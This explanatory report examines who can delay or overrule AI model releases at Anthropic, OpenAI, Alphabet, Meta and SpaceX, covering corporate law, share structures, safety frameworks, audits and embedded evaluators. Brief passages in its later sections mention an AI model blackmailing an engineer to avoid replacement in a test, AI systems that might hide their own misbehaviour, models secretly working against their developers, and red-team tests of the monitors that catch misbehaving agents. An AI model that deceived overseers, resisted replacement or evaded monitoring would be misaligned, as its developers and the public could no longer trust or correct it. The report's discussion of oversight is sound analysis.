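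Section 365 also gives directors broad protection. When they make a decision that involves the balance, they satisfy their duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not do something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company is not in itself a conflict, so a director with a large holding of Anthropic stock could still count as having none. Even failing to balance at all does not count as bad faith unless the director has a conflict or the charter provides otherwise. Such directors would therefore owe no damages if the company's charter has the usual clause shielding them from liability.

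Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Section 367 requires them to hold, together, at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth of shares. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic when it lists. Two percent of that is $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold means far more shareholders could sue once the company is listed.

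People whom the company endangers cannot enforce this law. Section 365 provides that directors owe them no duty merely because the company's conduct affects them or because they stand to gain from its stated purpose. A practical argument for this rule is that, without it, anyone with an interest in "the long term benefit of humanity" could sue Anthropic's directors, including households afraid that a release would cause a blackout and patients afraid that a delay would hold up a cure. A household that did lose power could still sue the company itself for negligence, but only after the damage had occurred.

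The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on its progress towards its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and the law does not require the report to be independently audited or published.

No court had interpreted these directors' duties until July 2026, when Cook decided a case about MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. MPower urgently needed cash, and two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would raise their combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for a better offer and then accepted the lenders' terms. Other shareholders sued, complaining that the committee had not searched hard enough for a deal that would dilute them less, so the case did not concern neglect of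 the public.

When directors sell control of an ordinary Delaware company, they must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that this duty does not apply to directors of a public benefit corporation, because they must balance three interests. He then dismissed the suit under the statute's protection for directors. The shareholders had complained only about their own money and had not alleged that the committee ignored students or the company's mission. He added that the committee's decision would have failed the "sound judgment" test only if MPower had received essentially nothing in return for what it gave.

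A company can also change its public purpose or give it up. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 charter gave its aim as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which the company later replaced with the present wording. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by May 2024. In Delaware, the board and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can do the same unless the charter makes it harder.

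### One proposal under both forms

Suppose a director of the company in the four-week example proposes delaying the model's release until the test is finished. Waiting would cost the company $1 billion and save it an expected $0.5 billion in damages, but society as a whole would be better off.

In an ordinary corporation, the board may vote to wait. Its members can reasonably believe that the $0.5 billion figure leaves out the customers and political goodwill the company would lose after a blackout, and a judge is very unlikely to second-guess them. Their legal position would be weak only if they accepted that waiting would leave shareholders worse off even in the long run, and waited anyway for the sake of the households. The board may also vote to release on Monday. The households have no good claim against the directors in any case, and shareholders have none if the directors informed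 themselves, acted in good faith and kept within the law.

The directors of a public benefit corporation may delay a release for the households' sake, even if shareholders will lose money. They may also consider the households and still release on Monday. If they release without considering the households, they breach the balancing duty, but only shareholders can sue, and those shareholders may well have profited from the release. A shareholder who sued over a delay would have little chance of winning, because the statute protects an informed decision to wait as much as an informed decision to release. According to CNA, Anthropic warns investors in the filing for its public listing that its board may not resolve such conflicts in their favour.

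OpenAI's charter goes beyond the statute. On safety and security questions, its directors must consider only the mission, so they could not count the $1 billion of lost profit as a reason to release. This is the strictest written duty at any of the developers, but it still leaves a lot to the directors' judgment. A director could sincerely believe that an early release serves humanity because hospitals need the model to find flaws in their networks, or because the revenue pays for safety research. The board also has to decide which questions are safety questions, and releasing a powerful model is always a commercial question too.

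Texas law makes the directors of SpaceX, xAI's parent, harder to sue. Under a 2025 statute that covers listed companies and others that opt in, a shareholder who challenges a director's decision must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. A company may also bar suits on its behalf by anyone who holds less than a set stake. That stake can be as high as 3 percent, or $30 billion of stock in a company worth $1 trillion. Directors of Texas companies are therefore at least as free as Delaware's to delay a model, and safer from lawsuits if they neglect to ask about it. Texas courts also haven't developed a line of oversight rulings like the one that began with *Caremark*.

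### Whether these duties can restrain an AI company

*Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by advisers to boards, argues that AI calls for no new directors' duties and that, without a federal framework, boards are the primary line of defence in the United States. The advisers think a board that has never seriously discussed AI may be failing to set up a reporting system, and that a board rushing to keep up with competitors may be failing to monitor the system it has. The post is mostly about companies that use AI, but its argument applies more strongly to those that build it. The SolarWinds ruling suggests that courts will be slower to find a breach than the advisers hope, at least where the company has broken no law.

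The strongest argument for the public benefit form concerns the sale of a company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have turned it down. This could matter a great deal for a frontier developer, since a buyer who cares less about safety may be able to pay more. The form makes much less difference to everyday release decisions, because an ordinary board can already delay a model and give long-term value as its reason.

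Lawyers who advise companies read the MPower ruling mainly as good news for boards. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues expect directors who are informed, disinterested and have a rational purpose to enjoy "significant protection and flexibility". In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations*, the law firm agrees that the protection is substantial, but warns that the public benefit corporation form is "not a free pass" and that directors should be clear about the interests they are weighing. The same flexibility also protects a board that chooses to move quickly. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, and she wonders whether competition, including from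 Chinese models, will lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink their safeguards.

Some corporate-law scholars would strengthen enforcement with a simpler kind of oversight suit, which people harmed by a company might also be able to bring. This would give directors more reason to consider the $450 billion loss. But the suits would mainly come after the harm, and directors and their insurers could pay only a tiny part of such a loss.

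The law professor Jesse Fried doubts that a company's legal form does much to resolve the conflict between profit and mission. In a paper that Fortune (2026) describes, he argues that OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation left that conflict unresolved. He considers Anthropic the better model, although it has not resolved the conflict either. OpenAI's present structure rests partly on an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to change the agreement should the structure keep it from getting a good price when it sells shares to the public.

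## Who can overrule management at the leading developers

The law leaves nearly every release decision to the directors' judgment, so it matters a lot who chooses the directors and who can remove them. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive controls the votes that elect the board, and nobody else in either company can overrule him for long. Anthropic and OpenAI each let a separate body, set up to serve the company's mission, choose directors. What those bodies could do in a dispute with management depends on the vote count.

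### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Public investors could buy only one of the company's five share classes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26th, describes all five.

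Class A shares, the ones on sale, each carry one vote and a claim on the company's profits. Class N shares carry the same claim but no vote, except where the law requires one. Class N shares are held mainly by business partners, including Amazon and Google. They generally become Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

The other three classes carry votes but no claim on profits. The single Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. This share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of any director the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose. The trust owns the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Employees other than the co-founders get Class E shares, which let them vote only on certain matters.

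The registration statement gives the founders 50.1 percent of the vote, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports the same figure from the revised prospectus. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* gives 51 percent, which looks rounded. Both figures leave out the founders' own Class A shares, which give each of the seven another 1.6 percent of the vote after the listing, according to Financial Express. Those shares add about 11 percent, so the founders have about 61 percent if they vote together.

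Each founder still in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the original seven can direct it (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Seven founders can deadlock only if someone abstains, but six could split three to three. Outside investors, who hold more than three quarters of the Class A shares, would then decide the vote.

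Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute the 50.1 percent. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could also give away 98 percent of their shares and keep an equal say. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent. At the offering price of $83, this would reduce each founder's stake from about $20 billion to around $4 billion without changing their vote.

The Class F share will eventually lapse, but accounts differ on when. Lichtenberg says it lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* puts the end about three years after fewer than three founders remain with the company. Both could be right if a founder can stay in Founder LLC for some years after leaving the company. After that, ordinary shareholders would elect the directors whom the trust does not. According to Reuters' *Who controls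 powerful AI?* on KSL.com, the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year.

### The seventh seat

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from 2023, set out a plan for the trust to elect a majority of the company's board within four years. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has reviewed the trust's influence, dates that majority to April 14th 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Palazzolo's list of directors from May also includes Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings, the software executive Jay Kreps and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The other three were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

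The trust has five trustee seats, one of which was empty in late October. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the American government on security. The trustees vote as a unit, cannot sell the Class T share and make no money from it.

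The trust's majority depends on a board seat it doesn't fully control. According to Head Topics, which condenses a report carried by CTV News, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and shareholders elect another three in votes that the founders decide. The trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

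Nasdaq's rules normally require that committee to consist of independent directors, but they exempt a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, Reuters reports. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee, where she can help reject the trust's nominee.

### Whether the trust could dismiss Amodei

The trustees could dismiss the chief executive only by acting through directors. They have power over who sits on the board, as NDTV Profit explains, but the registration statement gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Dismissing a chief executive takes a majority of the board, or four of seven votes at a full meeting.

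If the trustees came to believe that Amodei was releasing models recklessly, they could replace any of their own three directors who disagreed, which would secure three of the board's seven votes. They would need a fourth even if Amodei left the room, because a majority of the remaining six is still four. The three directors elected by shareholders owe their seats to the founders, so the seventh director would decide the outcome. If she agreed with the trust, the board could dismiss Amodei at one meeting. If she didn't, the trust could replace her only with the nominating committee's consent, which a committee under the founders' control would be unlikely to give.

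It also takes four directors to order the company to wait for the result of the unfinished safety test. The trustees cannot do this unless the seventh director or one of the founders' three sides with them.

Suppose the seventh director agrees and the board dismisses Amodei by four votes to three. The founders could not use their 50.1 percent to remove the trust's directors, because the Class F share carries no vote on those directors. They would have to overrule the trust itself, which its designers made possible from the start. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe" against them. The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful.

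That clause worried people outside the company. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that anyone who read the trust's governing document might immediately conclude it had no real power. Fortune reported in June 2026, before the listing, that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms in Anthropic's listing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would presumably do so through the Class E shares, which give them a vote on specified protections. A fight over Amodei's job could therefore depend on which side the staff took, and there is one precedent for how staff behave when a board dismisses a popular chief executive.

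### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and the non-profit's directors had no duty to make money for investors. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board. On November 17th four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chair and resigned the same day.

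Nobody had the formal power to reverse Altman's dismissal. But Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. The staff also had money at stake, since many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff that brought Altman back after five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

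The directors lost despite having the votes, because they would have been left running a company without employees. They also weakened their position by giving staff and investors almost no explanation. It is hard to know from one case whether a board that published detailed evidence would have kept more of the staff.

The episode is weaker evidence about whether directors can impose a delay. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that it was not caused by concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Few engineers would resign over a four-week wait for a test result. Still, if a chief executive ignores an order to wait, the directors' last resort is to dismiss him, and directors who expect the dismissal to fail may never give the order.

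Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, that weekend whether the same could happen there, and he said it could not. He had a point about the formal structure, since Anthropic's trustees choose directors and do not manage anything themselves. But the informal pressures are much the same. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, just as Microsoft had none at OpenAI, but Anthropic depends on them for computing and has committed to pay them about $225 billion for it, based on figures in the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic's staff hold valuable equity too, and on Mowshowitz's reading they also have a formal part in overruling the trust, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign.

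### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI later proposed to free its business from the non-profit's control, then dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Attorneys general supervise charities, so they could have gone to court to stop the non-profit from giving up control for too little in return. In October 2025 the two attorneys general accepted a different arrangement, in which the business became a public benefit corporation and the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26 percent of its shares. Microsoft took about 27 percent, and staff and other investors got the rest.

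The foundation alone appoints every director of the company, as Fortune describes, and it can remove them. Other shareholders could easily outvote it if board seats depended on shareholdings. Because they don't, investors who want a different board have to persuade the foundation.

The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can require the company to add safeguards to a model or hold it back, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. In the four-week example, the committee could stop Monday's launch without asking the chief executive or winning a vote of the company's board. No outside body at Anthropic has a comparable power. The committee's written power to halt covers releases but does not expressly mention training runs or the use of a model inside the company.

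OpenAI's undertakings to the two attorneys general protect this arrangement. Besides the promise that the company's directors will consider only the mission on safety questions, they include several rules about people and information:

- The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board and not on the company's. The first is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.
- The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and must receive the safety information that its directors receive.
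- Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors, including the chair, who do not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The requirement for two separate directors shows how much the two boards overlapped. When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If the company's board approves a reckless release, the foundation directors who could remove its members are mostly those same members. The two separate directors can see the papers and object, but they cannot outvote the rest.

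The other difficulty is financial. Anthropic's trustees gain nothing from a higher share price, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's charitable budget depends on one. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, and it intends to spend that money on curing diseases, among other things. Its directors could sincerely see a long delay as a loss to the people their grants would help.

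The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks its undertakings. No other outsiders have a specific AI safety agreement to enforce against any of these companies. The attorneys general can also agree to loosen the terms. Jesse Fried thinks OpenAI may ask them to do so before it goes public, and he told Fortune that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, OpenAI is not expected to go public before 2027.

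### Founders with the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own Alphabet shares that carry ten votes each, which gives them just over half of all votes. Both sit on the board, but neither is chief executive. If they agree, they can replace the directors and, through a new board, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Alphabet's management therefore answers to Page and Brin, but the company's charter doesn't give them a public mission, and they have a large financial interest in Google's success.

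Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 percent of the votes at Meta with less than 15 percent of the shares. Outside investors have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote. These proposals have failed, even though most of the votes he does not control have been in favour.

Elon Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Before SpaceX listed in June 2026, he held almost four fifths of the votes, according to regulatory filings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* finds that the listing concentrated power with Musk, while Anthropic's arrangement spreads it across seven people. The difference matters because four founders have to agree before the Class F share can be used. But the seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed united since, so outsiders should not count on a split.

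In another respect, Anthropic's founders are harder to dislodge than Google's or Meta's. High-vote shares at Alphabet and Meta generally lose their extra votes when a founder sells them, so founders gradually give up control as they sell. Anthropic's founders can sell or give away nearly all their shares and still keep 50.1 percent of the votes.

| Company | Who elects the board | Who can block a release | What outsiders can enforce |
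|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects three directors and shareholders, led by the founders, elect three. The seventh needs both the trust and the nominating committee. | Management, or any four directors | Shareholders with 2 percent or $2 million of stock can sue over the balancing duty |
| OpenAI | The foundation appoints all the directors | Management, a majority of the company's board, or the foundation's safety committee | The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce the undertakings, and shareholders with 2 percent can sue over the balancing duty |
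| Alphabet | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding just over half the votes | Management or a majority of the board, which Page and Brin can replace | Shareholders can sue over breaches of directors' ordinary duties |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding about 60 percent of the votes | Zuckerberg, or a majority of the board until he replaces it | The same as at Alphabet |
| SpaceX | Shareholders, with Musk in control | Musk, or a majority of the board until he replaces it | Shareholders can sue, but Texas law lets a company bar suits by holders of less than 3 percent |

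The table covers only what outsiders can do about how a company governs itself, not lawsuits over injuries or action by regulators.

### Protection from investors, and from everyone else

Founders defend these structures as protection from impatient investors. Suppose Anthropic waits four weeks, slips from first to last among its rivals and loses a tenth of its market value. An investment fund could buy shares in an ordinary company, blame the directors and campaign to replace them, but at Anthropic it could not win while the founders stayed united. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the listing that the extra votes, which Anthropic's leaders had never had, were meant to provide this protection.

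On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to resist business and political pressure and to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that new systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Shareholders can neither stop him from keeping that promise nor make him keep it. Mowshowitz interprets the registration statement to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own.

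Some evidence suggests that founder control is good for business. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may partly reflect which founders can get such terms, since investors accept them most readily from companies they badly want to own. Shareholder returns also do not measure harm to anyone else.

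Critics say founders with this much power are not accountable to shareholders. The Los Angeles Times calls the founders' control of Anthropic "impregnable" and says shareholders could do nothing about bad management. Meta is the clearest example of the risk. For years it resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and Zuckerberg's votes let him ignore them. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, The Straits Times reports.

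In that case outside shareholders favored safety, and giving them more control might have helped. It is much less likely to help with a release like the one in the four-week example, because a board that answered fully to investors would have more reason to launch. None of the five companies gives a vote to the households that might lose power.

The trust and the foundation are meant to represent them, but do so imperfectly. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's trust will run the company once enough founders have left, but that it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The four trustees' backgrounds support his view. Giving the trust the seventh seat outright would let it dismiss a reckless chief executive, but would also let a handful of unelected people take over one of the most valuable companies in the world. The failsafe against the trustees exists because its designers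 took that danger seriously.

OpenAI's safety committee has a narrower power, which may make it easier to use. It can delay one model for a month while the chief executive keeps his job and the staff keep most of the value of their shares, so nobody has much reason to revolt as in 2023. A committee made up mostly of the company's own directors may still be reluctant to use this power. If the foundation filled the committee with people who sit on the foundation's board but not the company's, OpenAI would have a check on management that no other developer has and that doesn't threaten anyone's job.

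## How safety information reaches the board, and who checks it

OpenAI's safety committee can hold a model back, but it relies on others to report the risks. Suppose the company in the four-week example finishes its test and finds that people of modest skill broke into a copy of a power company's network with the model's help. Perhaps a dozen engineers know at first. Managers then have to compare the result with the company's safety framework, an internal team has to check the safeguards, and an outside assessor may review both before the reports reach a board committee. Anyone along the way can soften the result or leave it out.

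### What the engineers measure

Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes a test of this kind at Anthropic in 2024. Newton Cheng, who ran the company's cybersecurity testing, started a thousand copies of a model and told each one to break into a simulated computer or website and steal data. Within minutes a copy reported that it had succeeded.

The result depends on how hard the engineers try. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average has a 78 percent chance of failing all of its first 50, so a team that stops at 50 will probably report that the model can't do the task. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed. Better instructions or tools can also raise the success rate, but a hurried team may not look for them. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the British testing organisation Apollo Research, told Mint that a company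 in a race can easily talk itself into cutting the work short unless it faces hard constraints.

The model may also distort the evidence. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could begin to cover up their own misbehaviour. It wants developers to give the tools that record what models do the same protection as any critical security system.

### Thresholds, and who applies them

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating an entire operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development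 too. A group of staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The board can reverse that decision.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cybersecurity level when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. Engineers also set an alert threshold to get a warning before a model reaches the level. The February 2025 version named several internal councils, made up of employees rather than Alphabet directors, that could approve the response to an alert.

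Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to treat cyberattacks as a risk to investigate but set no threshold for them, so the power-company result would not by itself have triggered a higher level at Anthropic in 2025. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were good enough, then told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust what they had decided. Since February 2026 the policy has centred on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers its safeguards sufficient.

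Managers at all three companies therefore make the initial decision, and they have a lot of room for judgment. They must decide what counts as "reasonably" well defended, and even a numerical threshold leaves close calls. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that in a 2025 test the model made people 2.5 times as successful at planning tasks related to biological weapons, just below the threshold for Anthropic's third safety level, ASL-3. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway, but a company in more of a hurry could have used the same figure to justify leaving them out.

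A company can also change its framework. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that it released Claude Opus 4 without the detailed warning tests the promise had covered. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the newer one contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. In 2026 it also dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Such changes make it harder for a director to know what "the model complies with our policy" means from one year to the next, though some are sensible, since in 2023 nobody knew much about testing such models.

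### Auditors who answer to the directors

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposes that AI companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, as banks and other large companies already do. The people who build and sell the product manage its risks from day to day. Risk specialists advise and challenge them, for example by setting rules for how a safety test must run. Internal auditors check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board rather than to the chief executive.

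In the example, the internal auditors would compare the log of the break-in test with the plan, ask why a run ended early, and check that a filter described in the safety report was switched on. They would not repeat the test. Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) argues that internal auditing would give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and give worried staff someone to approach. It also acknowledges that auditing slows work down, that managers may gain influence over the auditors, and that the arrangement depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. Such people are scarce, and developers would probably rather hire them to build models.

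There is some evidence that testing by outsiders helps. METR lists two exercises from 2026 that tested the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to catch AI agents misbehaving inside the companies. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's system, and another, with a colleague from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

Staff are less likely to raise a concern if they think they will be fired for it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says his former colleagues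 are now afraid to speak. An internal auditor who reports directly to the board would at least let staff raise a concern without sending anything outside the company.

### The White House Accord

On September 29th 2026 the leaders of six companies signed a page of commitments that resembles Schuett's design. Infosecurity Magazine lists them as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others train on. President Trump signed too. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

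1. Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
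4. An independent committee of the board that oversees and hears from everyone in the other layers and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The last layer matters most for the bad test result, because it lets the auditors report to the directors without going through the chief executive.

The National Law Review points out that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties or supervising agency, sets no qualifications for auditors, and does not require anyone to publish an audit. The committee must see that the company remedies a serious finding, but the accord does not specify anything else it must do. The accord also leaves "independent" undefined, which is a problem at Meta and SpaceX, where Zuckerberg and Musk have the votes to replace any director.

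At a meeting with administration officials on December 3rd, according to CNA (2026), the companies have since agreed to three steps by December 31st: forming their internal teams, hiring external auditors, and announcing how they will introduce controls on models' access to other systems. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by January 31st 2027, and each "will aim" to have had its board committee meet to review compliance by then.

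This order is a problem because the auditors arrive a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably check. If they helped write those standards, they would be auditing their own work. CNA also lists no date for a finished audit.

Many of the same companies made voluntary commitments on testing and openness to the Biden administration in 2023, and their record since then is mixed. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a review from the following summer that found more progress on safety testing and cybersecurity than on public reporting about what models can do. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep their commitments, only some said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

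The best argument for the accord is that rules about who checks whom may last longer than rules about how to build a model, because the technology changes quickly. The National Law Review suggests that Congress could later make the four layers compulsory, and the signatories allow that this "may make sense" over time. Illinois already requires safety audits by law, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Zuckerberg called the commitments "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Huang says more bluntly, in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, that a company unsure of a product's safety shouldn't release it.

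### Evaluators inside the company

An outside assessor usually sees what the company decides to show. For example, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on AI that automates research. The report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's own tests and a survey of how its staff used the models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) marks where the reviewers relied on unpublished evidence and states that they did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

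An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that the evaluator can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to the staff involved. In the example, the evaluator might hear about the break-in test from a colleague before any manager had summarized it.

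Anthropic has appointed two organisations so far. Accenture, a consulting company, will test models and safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. METR has six people at Anthropic, with company laptops, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may ask them to remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model design. METR may tell readers when it thinks a removal was unjustified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that only METR has this top level of access. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels,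 such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision. In the United States, government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and the law entitles them to see its books, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR has the advantage of being able to publish its findings, while bank examiners normally keep theirs secret.

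Banking also shows that access is not enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had found some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. METR has even less power to make Anthropic fix problems than those supervisors had over the bank.

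Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic. OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16th. Their terms, detailed in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
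| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities, within the access OpenAI agrees to |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only in-house |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

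OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unflattering. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned over lunch that a test had ended early. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

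In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. thezvi welcomes the project but objects that no assessor is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. This gap would matter in the four-week example. The assessors are looking at how models behave during training and internal use, so their work would probably not cover a test of how much a model helps an outside attacker.

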